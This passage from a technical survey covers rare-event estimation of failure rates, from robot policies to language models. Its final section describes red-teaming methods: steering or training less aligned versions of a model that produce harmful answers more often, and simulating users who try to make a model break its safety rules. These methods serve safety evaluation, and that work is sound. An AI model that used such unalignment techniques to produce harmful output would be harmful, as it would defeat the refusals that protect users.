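p ≈ (1/M) Σ w(x̃ⱼ) ĉ(x̃ⱼ) + (1/N) Σ w(xᵢ) [c(xᵢ) − ĉ(xᵢ)]

The first sum covers a very large number M of starts that the tester never runs. The second covers the N real runs and corrects for the surrogate's errors. The weight w(x) is the real-use density divided by the average density of all the proposals so far.

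Renganathan and Booth tested the method on two artificial functions with two inputs and on two engineering formulas, with ten repetitions of each. On one of the artificial functions, the first five runs missed three of the four failure regions, but the method had found all four after 45 runs. Its estimate settled after about 100 runs when the failure rate was 0.2%, and after about 200 when the rate was 9 in 100,000. About 75 runs were enough for a loaded beam with four inputs and a failure rate of 3.5 in 10,000, and fewer than 100 were enough for a shaft with five inputs and a failure rate of 4.7 in a million.

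These budgets are very small, but every test had fixed outcomes and a continuous score. On the artificial function with four failure regions, a weighted count of the same real runs without the surrogate's predictions consistently underestimated the failure rate, so most of the accuracy came from the surrogate.

### Whether the correction removes the bias

The two-part estimate is unbiased if the tester fixes the surrogate and the proposal before making the N real runs. Any error in the surrogate then changes the first sum, and the second sum cancels that change on average.

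Renganathan and Booth describe their estimate as unbiased, but their proof treats the proposals as fixed, whereas in the algorithm each proposal depends on earlier runs. They also fit the surrogate to nearly all the runs in the second sum. A Gaussian process without a noise term reproduces the outcomes it was fitted to, so c(x) − ĉ(x) is zero for those runs, and at most the latest batch of five can correct the surrogate's estimate.

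A tester can make the estimate unbiased again by reserving some of the budget for fresh runs after the last refit. These runs protect against small errors near the predicted boundary, where the proposal draws many starts, but offer little protection against a failure region far from that boundary.

For example, suppose p is 1 in 10,000 and the surrogate has missed a region that contains a fifth of the failures. Even if 30% of the fresh runs come from the operating distribution, each run has a 6 in a million chance of landing in that region. With 500 fresh runs per test, 997 tests out of 1,000 never reach the region and give an estimate that is typically 20% too low. In the other three, a single failure in the region adds 67 times the true failure rate to the estimate.

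When there are many inputs, a neural network can replace the Gaussian process. In *Proposal-Guided Greedy Surrogate Refinement for PDE-Driven High-Dimensional Rare-Event Estimation*, Gao and Karniadakis (2026) note that the number of runs classical surrogates need can grow rapidly with the number of inputs. Their network compresses the inputs for each start into a few numbers and learns only the region that the current proposal samples. In each round, they run starts that are near the predicted boundary but differ in their compressed descriptions. They then retrain the network and use it to guide a cross-entropy update of the proposal.

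On problems with up to 100 inputs, the method's reported accuracy is similar to that of adaptive importance sampling, with far fewer runs of the computationally intensive simulator. The simulators used solve physical equations and return a continuous score, so the method remains untested on a policy that reacts to random gusts.

### Running only the uncertain cases

A surrogate's predictions can also be used for the easy cases, with the simulator run only on the doubtful ones. In *Hybrid Monte Carlo for Failure Probability Estimation with Gaussian Process Surrogates*, Booth and Renganathan (2024) use part of the simulation budget to train a surrogate to locate the failure boundary. They then draw millions of starts from the operating distribution and simulate as many of those with the most uncertain predictions as the remaining budget allows. After refitting the surrogate, they count the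 failures, using the simulated outcome where they have one and the surrogate's prediction everywhere else.

They compared this hybrid with importance sampling guided by the same surrogate, giving each method the same number of simulator runs. They used half the runs to train the surrogate and half to make the estimate.

| Test function | Inputs | Failures per million | Total runs | Starts classified |
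|---|---|---|---|---|
| Herbie | 2 | 75 | 160 | 35 million |
| Ishigami | 3 | 190 | 400 | 15 million |
| Hartmann | 6 | 10 | 800 | 100 million |
| Plateau | 4 | 853 | 240 | 35 million |

The hybrid estimates were accurate on all four functions, and importance sampling was the least accurate method on each. On the Herbie and Ishigami functions, importance sampling was less accurate than the surrogate's predictions had been after half the runs. Booth and Renganathan attribute this to the small budgets, since a proposal fitted to a few predicted failures may cover the failure region poorly, and 80 or 200 weighted runs are too few to average out the resulting errors.

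The real runs help the hybrid mostly by improving its surrogate. In the Herbie test, the 35 million starts contain about 2,600 failures, and the hybrid runs only 80 starts in the simulator. Replacing 80 predictions with real outcomes can change the failure count by at most 3%. Any larger improvement must come from refitting the surrogate, which can change its predictions for many similar starts.

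The hybrid is biased because it doesn't check cases where the surrogate is confident. If the surrogate confidently classifies a failure region as safe, none of the starts in that region will be among the most uncertain ones, and drawing more starts won't help. Booth and Renganathan accept this bias because they consider precision more useful in practice than theoretical unbiasedness. Their results support that choice for smooth problems with few inputs and a budget of a few hundred runs.

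The hybrid was also applied to a simulation of air flowing around a wing, with seven inputs and a budget of 500 runs. Each run takes nearly 30 minutes without parallel computing. Two repetitions estimated that the wing performs too inefficiently in 3.37 and 3.43 cases per 10,000. Estimating this rate with a 10% error by simply counting failures would take about 290,000 runs, or roughly 17 years of computing. The agreement between the repetitions shows that the result hardly depends on the initial runs, but both used the same kind of surrogate and could share the same error.

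The method becomes impractical for very rare failures because it needs too many predictions. At a failure rate of 1 in a million, the surrogate must classify about 100 million starts to keep the sampling error at 10%. Booth and Renganathan did not test rates below 1 in 100,000.

The hybrid also requires that the same start always give the same outcome. If a risky start leads to a fall only once in 100 runs, a single run from it will usually succeed, and the hybrid will count the start as safe. A proposal from a surrogate still works in this case, as it did for LightDark, but the test needs at least the 9,900 runs calculated above.

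### Sampling error and surrogate error

*Variance based sensitivity analysis for Monte Carlo and importance sampling reliability assessment* (2020) measures how much of an estimate's error comes from the surrogate and how much from sampling its predictions. This helps the tester decide whether to make more real runs or more predictions. But the paper calculates the surrogate's share of the error from the Gaussian process itself, so that share can be far too small if the model misses a failure region.

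In Yeh's experiments, some of the test functions had four failure modes, and a mode counted as learned if the surrogate estimated its probability within a factor of two. At least one mode remained unlearned in 198 runs of the whole procedure, and all 198 underestimated the failure rate. Most of them ran out of budget, so the tester at least had a warning. But 17 met the stopping rule, which requires an estimated error of at most 2%, even though their estimates were between 38% and 89% of the true rate.

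The way the method searched for its next run strongly affected the results. On three functions with four modes, a search that followed the gradient of the acquisition function from several starting points missed at least one mode in 59 of 60 tests. AK-MCS, which chooses from a random pool, missed modes less often. Yeh recommends using pool selection by default and checking that the runs cover the input space.

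Sampling methods can also miss failure modes, as in the example of the pendulum that fell in two directions. But if they have sampled every mode well, the spread of the weighted outcomes is a valid measure of their error. For a surrogate's error estimate to be valid, the margin must also behave as the kernel assumes.

### The methods side by side

The table lists what each method requires and the number of runs in the experiments described so far.

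| Method | Inputs in the tests | Outcome needed | Control needed | Main source of error | Runs in the tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain Monte Carlo | Any number | Yes or no | None | Sampling variance | About 100/p for a 10% error |
| Splitting and subset simulation | Up to 100 | Failure score | Changing the inputs, or saving and restoring a run | Sampling variance, with correlated runs | About 70,000–100,000 |
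| Cross-entropy method | About 500 | Failure score | All varied inputs | Sampling variance | 70,000–600,000, including fitting |
| Learned failure predictor | 12 track numbers, or a body posture | Yes or no | Starting condition, plus a training log | Sampling variance | 750–15,000 to get within a factor of 3 |
| Step-by-step proposals | 20–1,200 disturbance values | Usually a failure score | Every disturbance the proposal changes | Sampling variance | About 50,000–90,000, in some cases excluding training |
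| Gaussian process on a score | 2–100, usually few | Failure score | All modelled inputs | Surrogate bias | Tens to about 1,000 |
| Gaussian process on yes-or-no outcomes | 2 | Yes or no | All modelled inputs | Surrogate bias | About 400–1,000 |
| Surrogate that supplies the proposal | 2–5 | Failure score | All modelled inputs | Sampling variance with fresh runs, otherwise also surrogate bias | About 75 to a few hundred |
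| Hybrid of surrogate and simulator | 2–7 | Failure score | All modelled inputs | Surrogate bias | 160–800 |

The run counts depend on the test systems as much as on the methods. The Gaussian process tests with the fewest runs used smooth, deterministic problems with few inputs, while each F-16 run in the step-by-step tests involved 1,200 random values.

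## Assumptions about the test environment, and failures that no run reveals

An estimated failure rate describes a policy in one simulator, under one operating distribution. The stated error covers only how much the estimate would vary if the tester repeated the test with new random numbers. It leaves out any mistake that all the repetitions share, such as simulated brakes that are stronger than the real ones, or a kind of fall that never happens in any run.

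### The operating distribution

In the earlier example with one starting variable, the robot falls when its lean exceeds 3.719 standard deviations, which happens once in 10,000 episodes. Suppose real leans vary 10% more than the tester assumes, so their standard deviation is 1.1 instead of 1. The threshold is then 3.38 standard deviations from the mean, and the robot falls 3.6 times as often. More runs can't correct this, because they all use the wrong distribution. This error affects estimates of rarer failures even more. With the threshold at 6, the same 10% raises the failure rate from 1 in a billion to 25 in a billion.

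When a method needs few test runs, most of the work can therefore be collecting data. A 1% error in the standard deviation changes p by about 15%, so the tester must know the standard deviation to within 0.7% to get p to within 10%. Locating the threshold took only 12 runs, but estimating the standard deviation this precisely takes about 11,000 recorded leans, even if the tester already knows that the leans follow a bell curve centred on zero.

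Real gusts may not follow a bell curve. Huang, Lam and Liu (2024), in *Propagation of Input Tail Uncertainty in Rare-Event Estimation*, studied failures that occur when the sum of several random inputs exceeds a limit, which happens about once in 100,000 trials. They removed the top 0.1% of each input's distribution to imitate records without extreme values. The resulting error in the estimated failure rate was smallest for bell-curve inputs. For inputs with heavy tails, which produce extreme values far more often, the estimate dropped almost to zero. With bell-curve gusts, a fall typically follows many gusts that are each a little stronger than usual, and even a short record contains plenty of those. With heavy tails, a fall typically comes from a single enormous gust, which the record may not include.

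Huang and colleagues also drew inputs directly from recorded data. With ten inputs per trial and 100,000 recorded values, most estimates were within 50% of the true rate when the tails were light. When the tails were heavy, at least three quarters of the estimates were too low. The bootstrap, which resamples the records to estimate the error, vastly understated it. They conclude that the most dependable remedy for heavy tails is to record many more than 1/p values, which may be as hard as counting failures directly.

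The tester also has to know how disturbances depend on one another. In the earlier example with 100 gusts, the robot falls after three strong gusts in a row, and each gust is independently strong with probability 1/100. If strong gusts are just as common overall but one in ten is followed by another strong gust, the robot falls about 90 times as often.

*PAC Finite-Time Safety Guarantees for Stochastic Systems with Unknown Disturbance Distributions* (2026) uses recorded disturbances instead of assuming a distribution. Its method guarantees, with a chosen confidence, that a system stays within a safe set at its next step with probability at least 1 − ε. But the risks add up over an episode, so keeping the total below 1 in 100,000 over 300 steps requires an ε of about 1 in 30 million. By the rule for tests without failures, showing this with 95% confidence takes about 90 million recorded disturbances.

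A tester can check how sensitive an estimate is to the assumed operating distribution without new runs. Changing the distribution changes a run's importance weight but not its outcome, so the tester can recalculate the weights for, say, a standard deviation of 1.1 and compare the estimates. With a Gaussian process, the tester only has to average the predictions again over the new distribution. Estimates from weighted runs become unreliable, however, if the new distribution favours starts that the proposal rarely drew.

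### The simulator, the policy and the failure detector

*Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (Dietrich, Krasowski and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of how much a test's result can depend on the simulator. They took a set of starting distances and speeds from which a car that brakes at 8 m/s² should always be able to avoid hitting the car ahead. When they reduced the braking to 3 m/s², 0.845% of the starts in that set led to a collision. A test with the stronger brakes should find no collisions, however many runs it includes.

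Real trials reveal only large differences between simulated and real failure rates. Suppose a simulated robot falls once in 110,000 episodes, and the real robot completes 3,000 trials without a fall. At 95% confidence, the real failure rate could still be as high as 1 in 1,000, which is 110 times the simulated rate. Comparing milder events, such as staggers, takes fewer trials, but a simulator can model staggers accurately and still mispredict what happens when a foot slips.

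Testers who set the starting conditions can also create unrealistic ones. A real robot reaches a deep lean while moving, and its policy may remember the previous few seconds. If the tester places the robot in the same lean at rest, with the policy's memory empty, the robot's chance of falling may be quite different.

Each estimate also applies to only one version of the policy. An update can change which starts lead to failure, and recalculating the weights doesn't correct for that. Old runs can still guide a new test, but this assumes that the old and new versions fail from similar starts. Learning from weaker versions of the policy relies on the same assumption.

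Estimating a rare failure rate also requires a very reliable failure detector. If p is 1 in 100,000 and the detector raises a false alarm in one of every 10,000 successful episodes, the measured rate is about 11 times p. People can review the reported failures and remove the false alarms. Missed failures are harder to find because they are mixed in with hundreds of thousands of real successes.

### A proposal that misses a failure mode

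Suppose the robot falls when it leans more than 3.719 standard deviations in either direction, so its failure rate p is 2 in 10,000. The tester knows only about forward falls and draws leans from a bell curve centred 3.719 standard deviations forward. In 10,000 runs, the robot falls about 5,000 times, always forward. The estimate is 1 in 10,000 with a stated relative error of 2%, but the true rate is twice as high.

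The proposal can produce backward leans, so the estimate is still unbiased. But the first backward fall would take about 20 trillion runs on average, and it would have a weight of at least a billion. With such falls included, the relative variance per run is about 13 trillion, compared with 5,000 for a plain count. The relative variance estimated from the 10,000 runs is only about 4.

*Deep Probabilistic Accelerated Evaluation* (Arief, Huang and colleagues, 2020) proves that the problem gets worse as failures get rarer. The true relative variance grows exponentially as the thresholds move outward, while the error estimated from a test of realistic length stays small. The missing failures can even be more common than the ones found. If backward falls began at a lean of 2.975, the true rate would be nearly 16 times the estimate, and the stated error would still be 2%. This also happens with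 learned proposals, as in the pendulum example where one of the two directions of falling was lost.

Choi and Glynn (2025), in *Logarithmic Accuracy in Importance Sampling via Large Deviations*, analyse tests that have too few runs for their proposal distribution. Such a test estimates only the probability of the failures that the proposal can reach in that many runs. The estimate rises as runs are added, so a tester who stops once the measured variance looks small may stop too early. The number of runs needed grows exponentially with the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the true distribution of failures and the proposal. The tester can't calculate this divergence without already knowing the failures.

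*The sample size required in importance sampling* (2015) proves that stopping on the measured variance is unsound in principle. For any tolerance, the stopping rule will very probably be met within some fixed number of runs, no matter how bad the proposal is. That number is about 10³⁰³ for a tolerance of 0.1, so the theorem can't be used to predict when a real test will stop. But it does show that a small measured variance is necessary for an accurate estimate, not sufficient.

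### A Gaussian process that is confident and wrong

A Gaussian process can miss a failure that lies between two successful runs. Suppose the robot stays upright from leans of 1 and 2, with margins of 1.36 and 0.86. With the squared exponential kernel from the earlier example (v = 1, ℓ = 2), the predicted margin at 1.5 is 1.14, with a standard deviation of 0.044. A fall there would be 26 standard deviations from the prediction. But suppose the robot's foot catches on a ledge whenever the lean is between 1.45 and 1.55. These leans make up 1.3% of all starts, so the true failure rate is about 130 times the estimate. An acquisition function that selects starts with uncertain outcomes wouldn't choose a run in that range.

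With the same two runs, the rougher Matérn 1/2 kernel gives a 1.5% chance of a fall at 1.5.

### Checks and their limits

The effective sample size measures how even the importance weights are. If w̄ᵢ is the weight of run i divided by the sum of all the weights, then

ESS = 1 / Σ w̄ᵢ²

*Advances in Importance Sampling* (2021) explains that the effective sample size ranges from 1, when one run has all the weight, to N, when all weights are equal. In the example with falls in both directions, the 5,000 forward falls have an effective sample size of about 1,900, which seems adequate because the sample contains no backward falls.

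Over all 10,000 runs, including the successes, the effective sample size is typically only about 14. It would be the same if the robot could only fall forward, in which case the proposal would be excellent, so the low value is not a reliable warning. *Rethinking the Effective Sample Size* (2018) criticizes the measure for ignoring the quantity that the tester wants to estimate. The measure also never drops below 1, so it can't reveal an infinite variance.

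*Pareto Smoothed Importance Sampling* (2015) describes a more detailed check, which fits a curve to the largest weights and uses the curve's shape to judge whether the estimate is reliable. A shape parameter above 0.7 means the error estimate is unreliable. In the example, no forward fall has a weight above 0.001, so the check gives no warning when applied to the falls.

Methods based on Markov chains have a similar problem. A common diagnostic, R̂, compares the variation within chains with the variation between them. If every chain contains only forward falls, R̂ can indicate convergence even if the policy also fails in other ways. *Convergence of Independence Metropolis-Hastings Algorithms in High Dimensions* (2026) shows that diagnostics calculated from the output are not reliable in general for chains that propose each new sample independently of the last.

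Drawing some of the runs from the operating distribution limits the weights. If a tenth of the runs come from it, no weight can exceed 10. But a test of 10,000 runs then includes only about 1,000 from the operating distribution, and nine times out of ten none of these ends in a backward fall. When one does, the estimate rises from 1 to 11 in 10,000, which is too high but shows that the proposal missed a type of failure.

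Comparing several proposals can also expose a missing mode. Arief and colleagues tested a car that follows a human-driven one, and the cross-entropy method estimated a higher crash rate with 64 bell curves than with one. Missing modes usually make an estimate too low, so the difference suggests the single curve missed some crashes. Agreement between estimates is weaker evidence that no mode is missing, because all the proposals can miss the same one.

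A parallel plain Monte Carlo test detects only large omissions. If backward falls begin at 2.975, 10,000 plain runs produce about 16 falls instead of the expected one, which reveals the error. If they begin at 3.719, the same number of runs produces about two falls, which could easily be chance. Reliably distinguishing two falls per 10,000 runs from one takes about 100,000 plain runs.

No proposal protects better than plain Monte Carlo against every possible hidden failure. A proposal that draws some starts more often than in real use must draw others less often. If the hidden failures occur from those other starts, weighted runs are less likely to reach them than plain runs are.

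### Guarantees from plain and weighted runs

The exact binomial interval allows for failures that no test run revealed, without assuming where they occur. It requires only that the runs be independent and drawn from the operating distribution, but it needs as many runs as estimating the failure rate by simply counting failures.

Dietrich and colleagues derive an upper limit for weighted runs. They draw a share α of the starts from a region where a surrogate predicts failures and the rest from the operating distribution, so no weight exceeds W = 1/(1 − α). Let Zᵢ be the weight of run i if it fails and 0 otherwise, with average Z̄ and sample variance V. With confidence 1 − β,

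p ≤ Z̄ + √(2V ln(2/β)/N) + 7W ln(2/β)/(3(N − 1))

The last term allows for failures that no run has reached. In the example with falls in both directions, drawing a tenth of the runs from the operating distribution gives W = 10. After 10,000 runs, the 95% limit is typically about 0.87%, or 44 times the true rate. This limit is valid even though the runs include no backward falls, but 10,000 plain runs with two falls would give a tighter limit of 0.063%.

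The last term also prevents the method from certifying very low rates with few runs. Even with no failures and W close to 1, the 95% limit is about 8.6/N, compared with 3/N for a plain test. Certifying a rate of 1 in 100,000 therefore takes at least 860,000 weighted runs, whereas 300,000 plain runs without a failure are enough.

The method does better when failures are more common. In the braking test, where the true rate was 0.845%, Dietrich and colleagues found that the gap between their limit and the true rate shrank roughly in proportion to 1/N, compared with 1/√N for the binomial limit. The faster rate can't last indefinitely, because some runs always come from the operating distribution and the variance never reaches zero.

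They also tested a simulated quadrotor with 12 state variables that has to stay within a range of heights. The true failure rate was about 1.37%. After a million runs, at 99.9999% confidence, their limit was 1.38% and the binomial limit was 1.43%. The formula gives about 1.39% even for a perfect surrogate if the weighted average matches the true rate, so the typical improvement is probably a little smaller than in this test. The surrogate missed some failures, but the limit is still valid because it doesn't depend on the surrogate being right.

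### Guarantees from assumptions about the failure region

Sorokin and Rao calculate a credible interval from a Gaussian process. Let ē be the chance that the surrogate has the wrong sign at a start, averaged over the operating distribution. The expected error of the estimated failure rate is at most ē, so by Markov's inequality a 95% interval extends 20ē on either side of the estimate. After three runs in the earlier leaning example, ē was about 17%, so the interval covers the whole range from 0 to 1. For a failure rate of 1 in 10,000, narrowing the interval to ±10% of that rate requires ē to be at most 5 in 10 million.

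On five benchmark problems, the intervals contained the true rate, and the error was usually at most a tenth of what the interval allowed. But the 95% figure applies only to functions that behave as the kernel assumes. In the ledge example, the model assigns almost no probability to a fall near 1.5, so falls there add almost nothing to the interval.

Arief and colleagues developed Deep-PrAE to give an upper bound on the failure probability that doesn't rely on finding every failure mode. It assumes that if an episode ends in failure, any episode at least as extreme in every input does too. Under this assumption, one success proves that all milder episodes are safe.

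Suppose a robot faces two gusts, and the strength of each is the absolute value of a standard normal variable. If the robot stays upright in one run where both gusts have strength 4, the assumption implies that it also stays upright whenever neither exceeds 4. The failure rate is then at most 1.3 in 10,000. Without the assumption, establishing the same limit with 95% confidence takes about 24,000 runs without a failure.

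The full method has five steps:

1. Collect successes and failures with a search method, such as cross-entropy.
2. Mark every episode that is milder than an observed success as safe.
3. Train a neural network to predict failures, and adjust its cut-off until it predicts success only for episodes marked as safe.
4. Find the most probable point in each part of the remaining region, and build a proposal with a bell curve centred on each.
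5. Estimate the probability of the remaining region with importance sampling.

The remaining region contains all the failures, so its probability is an upper bound on p. The last step uses only the network and needs no further episodes. The network also gives the region a simpler boundary. In the car-following test, it reduced the number of bell curves from 5,644 to 42.

Arief and colleagues also tried Deep-PrAE on an artificial problem with two inputs, two failure modes and failure rates as low as a few in 10²⁴. The cross-entropy method with a single bell curve gave estimates about 50% too low, though its stated error was mostly below 5%. Splitting gave estimates 30–40% too low. The bounds from Deep-PrAE always contained the true rate. In the car-following test, plain Monte Carlo found no crashes and the true rate is unknown, so the bounds can't be checked there.

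Many policies violate the assumption. The robot may take a recovery step only when pushed hard, so it could survive a strong push but fall from a mild one. The upper bound could then be lower than the true failure rate. Arief and colleagues offer no guarantee for such cases, but suggest learning a transformation of the inputs that makes the assumption hold. The original method also requires inputs that follow a bell curve. *Certifiable Deep Importance Sampling for Rare-Event Simulation of Black-Box Systems* (Arief, Bai and colleagues, 2021) extends it to other distributions with light tails.

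All these guarantees also depend on the operating distribution and the simulator. DNV's *Why rare failures matter for the assurance of embodied AI* states both conditions for the certification of starting sets, a method that a DNV researcher helped develop. The table lists what else each guarantee requires.

| Guarantee | Further assumptions | Allows for an unseen failure mode? | Result in tests |
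|---|---|---|---|
| Exact binomial interval | Independent plain runs | Yes | Upper limit of 1.43% for a true rate of 1.37% |
| Weighted estimate with its standard error | The runs have reached every important failure mode | No | About 50% too low, with a stated error mostly below 5% |
| Upper limit from weighted runs | Independent runs and a known maximum weight | Yes | Upper limit of 1.38% for a true rate of 1.37% |
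| Gaussian process credible interval | Fixed outcomes, and a margin that behaves as the kernel assumes | Only where the model is uncertain | Contained the true rate on five benchmarks, with rates from 0.7% to 50% |
| Deep-PrAE upper bound | Fixed outcomes, light-tailed inputs, and no success more extreme than a failure | Yes, if the assumptions hold | Contained the true rate on the problem with two inputs |

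## Rare failures of language models

A language model writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It draws each token at random with probabilities that the developer can read, so the formula for reweighting a policy's own actions gives the exact weight of a whole answer. If the model is an agent that runs commands, the probabilities of the commands' results cancel from the weight, as the simulator's physics did for disturbances.

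Suppose a model drops a minus sign in one answer out of 100,000. Estimating that rate with a relative error of 10% takes about 10 million answers sampled from the model, but only 100 from a proposal that drops the sign half the time and otherwise matches the model. A real proposal also shifts the probabilities of other tokens a little, which reduces this advantage as answers get longer. If the likelihood ratio at each token has a second moment of 1.01, the estimate needs about 1,350 answers when each has 200 tokens, and about 4 million when each has 1,000.

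The tester also has to run a second, altered model and read the output probabilities of both. Usually only a model's developer can do this, unless the model's weights are public.

### The prompt and the answer

Two things vary in real use, the prompt x and the sampled answer y. With r(x) the probability of the prompt in real use, π(y|x) the model's probability of giving answer y to it, and c(x, y) equal to 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise, the failure rate is

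p = Σ r(x) Σ π(y|x) c(x, y)

The prompt corresponds to the robot's starting condition, and the random sampling of tokens corresponds to the gusts. Choosing only the prompts leaves the answers random, while a tester who changes only how answers are sampled gets the failure rate for one prompt at a time and still has to average over prompts.

### Searching over prompts

Wu and Hilton made an early attempt in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024). According to *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, they estimated how often a given token was the model's most likely next token when only the input was random. They built proposals for the input with gradient and Markov chain searches. Wang and colleagues point out that this approach needs a newly tuned proposal for each behaviour.

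In *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026) used the cross-entropy method to choose prompts. They turned nine school maths problems into templates with slots for names and numbers. Each template has about 100,000 versions, all equally likely under the operating distribution. The proposal gives each value in each slot its own probability, and each of ten rounds raises the probabilities of values that occur in failed prompts. The final proposal draws 10% to 50% of its prompts uniformly, so no weight exceeds 10.

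A prompt counts as a failure when the majority of K answers to it are wrong. Voting averages out much of the randomness in the answers and leaves the prompts that a model reliably gets wrong. On one template, the method reduced the number of tests for Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite by a factor of 1.06 with 4 votes, 2.75 with 8 and 156 with 16. The failures were also highly concentrated. For gpt-oss-20b, 82% of the failures on one template involved the fraction 2/7.

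The factor of 156 is an outlier. With the most votes and a uniform share of 10%, the median saving over 17 combinations of model and template is a factor of 4.6, and one combination shows no saving. Even these figures are optimistic, because Kim and colleagues picked the best sample sizes afterwards, from those whose intervals contained the true rate about as often as they should. A tester who doesn't know the true rate can't do this. The rates are also for answers chosen by vote, while most users get a single answer, for which Kim and colleagues expect the method to work less well.

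"Five nines" means 99.999% correct answers, or a failure rate of 1 in 100,000. The precise estimates are for rates at least ten times higher, roughly 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000. When a model never failed in a million tests, Kim and colleagues give an exact binomial upper limit of 5.3 per million, based on direct counting rather than the proposal. The estimates can still distinguish models that score similarly on ordinary benchmarks. On one template, gpt-oss-20b failed 254 times per million and Qwen2.5-Math-7B failed 614 times.

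The method would have more difficulty with rarer failures because it has no intermediate thresholds. It updates the proposal using only outright failures, so a round without any leaves the proposal unchanged. At a failure rate of 1 in 100,000, even a round of 100,000 prompts, the largest in the experiments, has a 37% chance of containing none.

### Less aligned models as proposals

Developers train models to refuse harmful requests, so a version with weaker refusals produces harmful answers more often. That version can serve as a proposal, much as earlier versions of the humanoid policy helped locate the final policy's falls.

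Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, make such versions by activation steering. They add a fixed vector to the model's internal activations while it writes, and vary the vector's strength to produce a family of models. A judge decides which answers are harmful. They then select the proposal closest to the ideal one from this family and estimate the probability of a harmful answer separately for each query.

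*Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* reports that this method needs 10 to 20 times fewer samples for harmful answers with probabilities around 1 in 10,000. It also notes that steering first requires examples of the harmful behaviour, which are hard to collect when failures are very rare.

Iterative Unalignment avoids this requirement by training the proposal. It starts from a formula for the relative variance of one weighted answer:

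relative variance = (1 − r)/r + χ²/r

Here r is the share of the proposal's answers that fail, and χ² measures how unevenly the proposal has amplified the different failing answers. If it has multiplied all their probabilities by the same factor, χ² is zero. Training therefore adjusts the model's weights to increase a surrogate signal, a smooth quantity that tends to rise as failure becomes more likely, and penalizes every departure from the original model's token probabilities. The penalty grows when the importance weights become too uneven.

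The tests used GPT-2 Small and Gemma-2, which have about 120 million and 2.6 billion parameters, both tiny by current standards. In most tests the prompt was fixed and the "failure" was the appearance of a particular token in a continuation of 10 to 50 tokens. This stands in for harmful output because its true probability is easy to calculate. The calculation adds up, for each ordinary continuation, the model's probability of the target token at every position until that token first appears. The average of these sums is the true rate, even if the token never appears, and it is reliable down to about 1 in a billion.

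For 50-token continuations with rates between 1 in 100 million and 1 in 10 million, the trained proposal needed about 1,100 answers to estimate the rate within a factor of ten 95% of the time, while plain Monte Carlo needed 92 million. Including the computation used for training, the trained proposal reduced total computation about 950-fold. Cross-entropy baselines did not measurably reduce computation on these longer continuations.

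When failures are more common, training uses more compute than it saves. In the tests below, three given tokens had to appear in a given order within ten tokens. A figure below 1 in the last column means plain Monte Carlo used less compute.

| Failure rate | Answers, plain Monte Carlo | Answers, trained proposal | Saving in computation, with training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 390 | 1,156 | 96 | 0.017 times |
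| 1 in 9,700 | 28,999 | 256 | 0.42 times |
| 1 in 33,000 | 99,215 | 256 | 1.4 times |
| 1 in 174,000 | 521,040 | 512 | 7.6 times |
| 1 in 800,000 | 2,402,465 | 1,152 | 35 times |

In every row, the trained proposal takes about as much compute as generating 68,000 ordinary answers, nearly all of it for training. At a failure rate of p, plain Monte Carlo needs only about 3/p answers for this loose accuracy, because one observed failure is usually enough to estimate the rate within a factor of ten. The two methods take equal compute at a failure rate of about 1 in 23,000. When the three tokens could appear in any order, the proposal had more kinds of failure to cover, and it used one-eleventh as much compute as plain Monte Carlo at a failure rate of 1 in 270,000.

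The surrogate signal would be harder to choose for real failures than for a token, where the signal is the token's log-probability. For an agent that might delete important data, the researchers suggest using a step the failure requires, such as issuing a delete command. A signal that is too broad only wastes samples, but one that excludes a kind of failure can make the proposal less likely to produce it, and the weights of the sampled answers may not reveal the omission.

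### Failure scores and milestones

Staged methods need a failure score, but refusals have no obvious measure like head height. SCARCE learned such a score for handwritten digits. For language models, it takes the score from the internal activations of Llama Guard 3, a model that classifies text as safe or unsafe.

Wang and colleagues consider a population of users in which a share η tries to make the model break its safety rules and the rest ask ordinary questions. They estimate the probability of a violation per turn of conversation. When η was at least 1 in 1,000, the estimates differed from reference values by 2.6% on average. But the reference values were uncertain by about 28% in either direction, which is too uncertain to confirm that the estimates are accurate to 2.6%. On a second style of attack, the difference was 2.9% after they refitted the correction for precision and recall.

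The score that worked best on digits did worse on language, so a tester needs a way to choose a score without knowing the true failure rate. Wang and colleagues propose choosing by the divergence between the scores of normal and failing examples. Across six families of scores, ranking the families by this divergence had a correlation of 0.83 with ranking them by accuracy. With only six families, this correlation falls just short of the usual 5% significance level, and they call the evidence preliminary.

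A simpler calculation may often work as well when failures are rare mainly because attackers are rare. Suppose attackers trigger a violation in 10% of their turns and ordinary users trigger one once in a million turns. If η, the share of turns that come from attackers, is 1 in 1,000, the overall rate is about 1 in 10,000. The tester can estimate the attackers' rate to within a relative error of 10% from 900 simulated attack turns, then multiply it by η. η and the rate among ordinary users are harder to estimate.

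People testing agents have also estimated the success rate on a long task by splitting it into milestones and multiplying the success rates of the parts. Højmark and colleagues found in *Analyzing Probabilistic Methods for Evaluating Agent Capabilities* (2024) that this method reduces the variance of the estimate but introduces a bias, and that it underestimated the success rate on many realistic tasks.

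The bias can arise when testers start the later parts of a task from a standard state. Suppose an agent finishes the first half of a task in 10% of runs. In half of those runs it has also left itself notes, and it then completes the task 20% of the time. In the other half it never completes the task. Its true success rate is therefore 1%. If every test of the second half starts from a standard state without the notes, and the agent succeeds in 2% of those tests, the estimate is only 10% × 2% = 0.2%. Multilevel splitting avoids this error by resuming from states that the policy reached in earlier runs.

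### ProEval and average scores

*ProEval* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) also uses a Gaussian process, but to estimate a language model's average error on a benchmark from a few questions. It fits the Gaussian process in advance to other models' results, to capture which questions models tend to get right or wrong together. It then selects the questions that most reduce the uncertainty of the average.

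They report needing 8 to 65 times fewer samples than competing methods to reach an error of at most one percentage point on four benchmarks, with Gemini 2.5 Flash as the tested model. Often one or two questions were enough, so nearly all the information came from the other models.

Accuracy to within one percentage point is too coarse for measuring rare failures. If a model fails once in 100,000 answers, guessing zero would easily meet this standard without testing any questions. Across nine benchmarks, with 1% of the questions tested, the best-performing version had errors between 0.2 and 6.7 percentage points, compared with 4 to 11 points for random sampling. This is a large improvement for average scores, but even an error of 0.2 points is 200 times a failure rate of 1 in 100,000.

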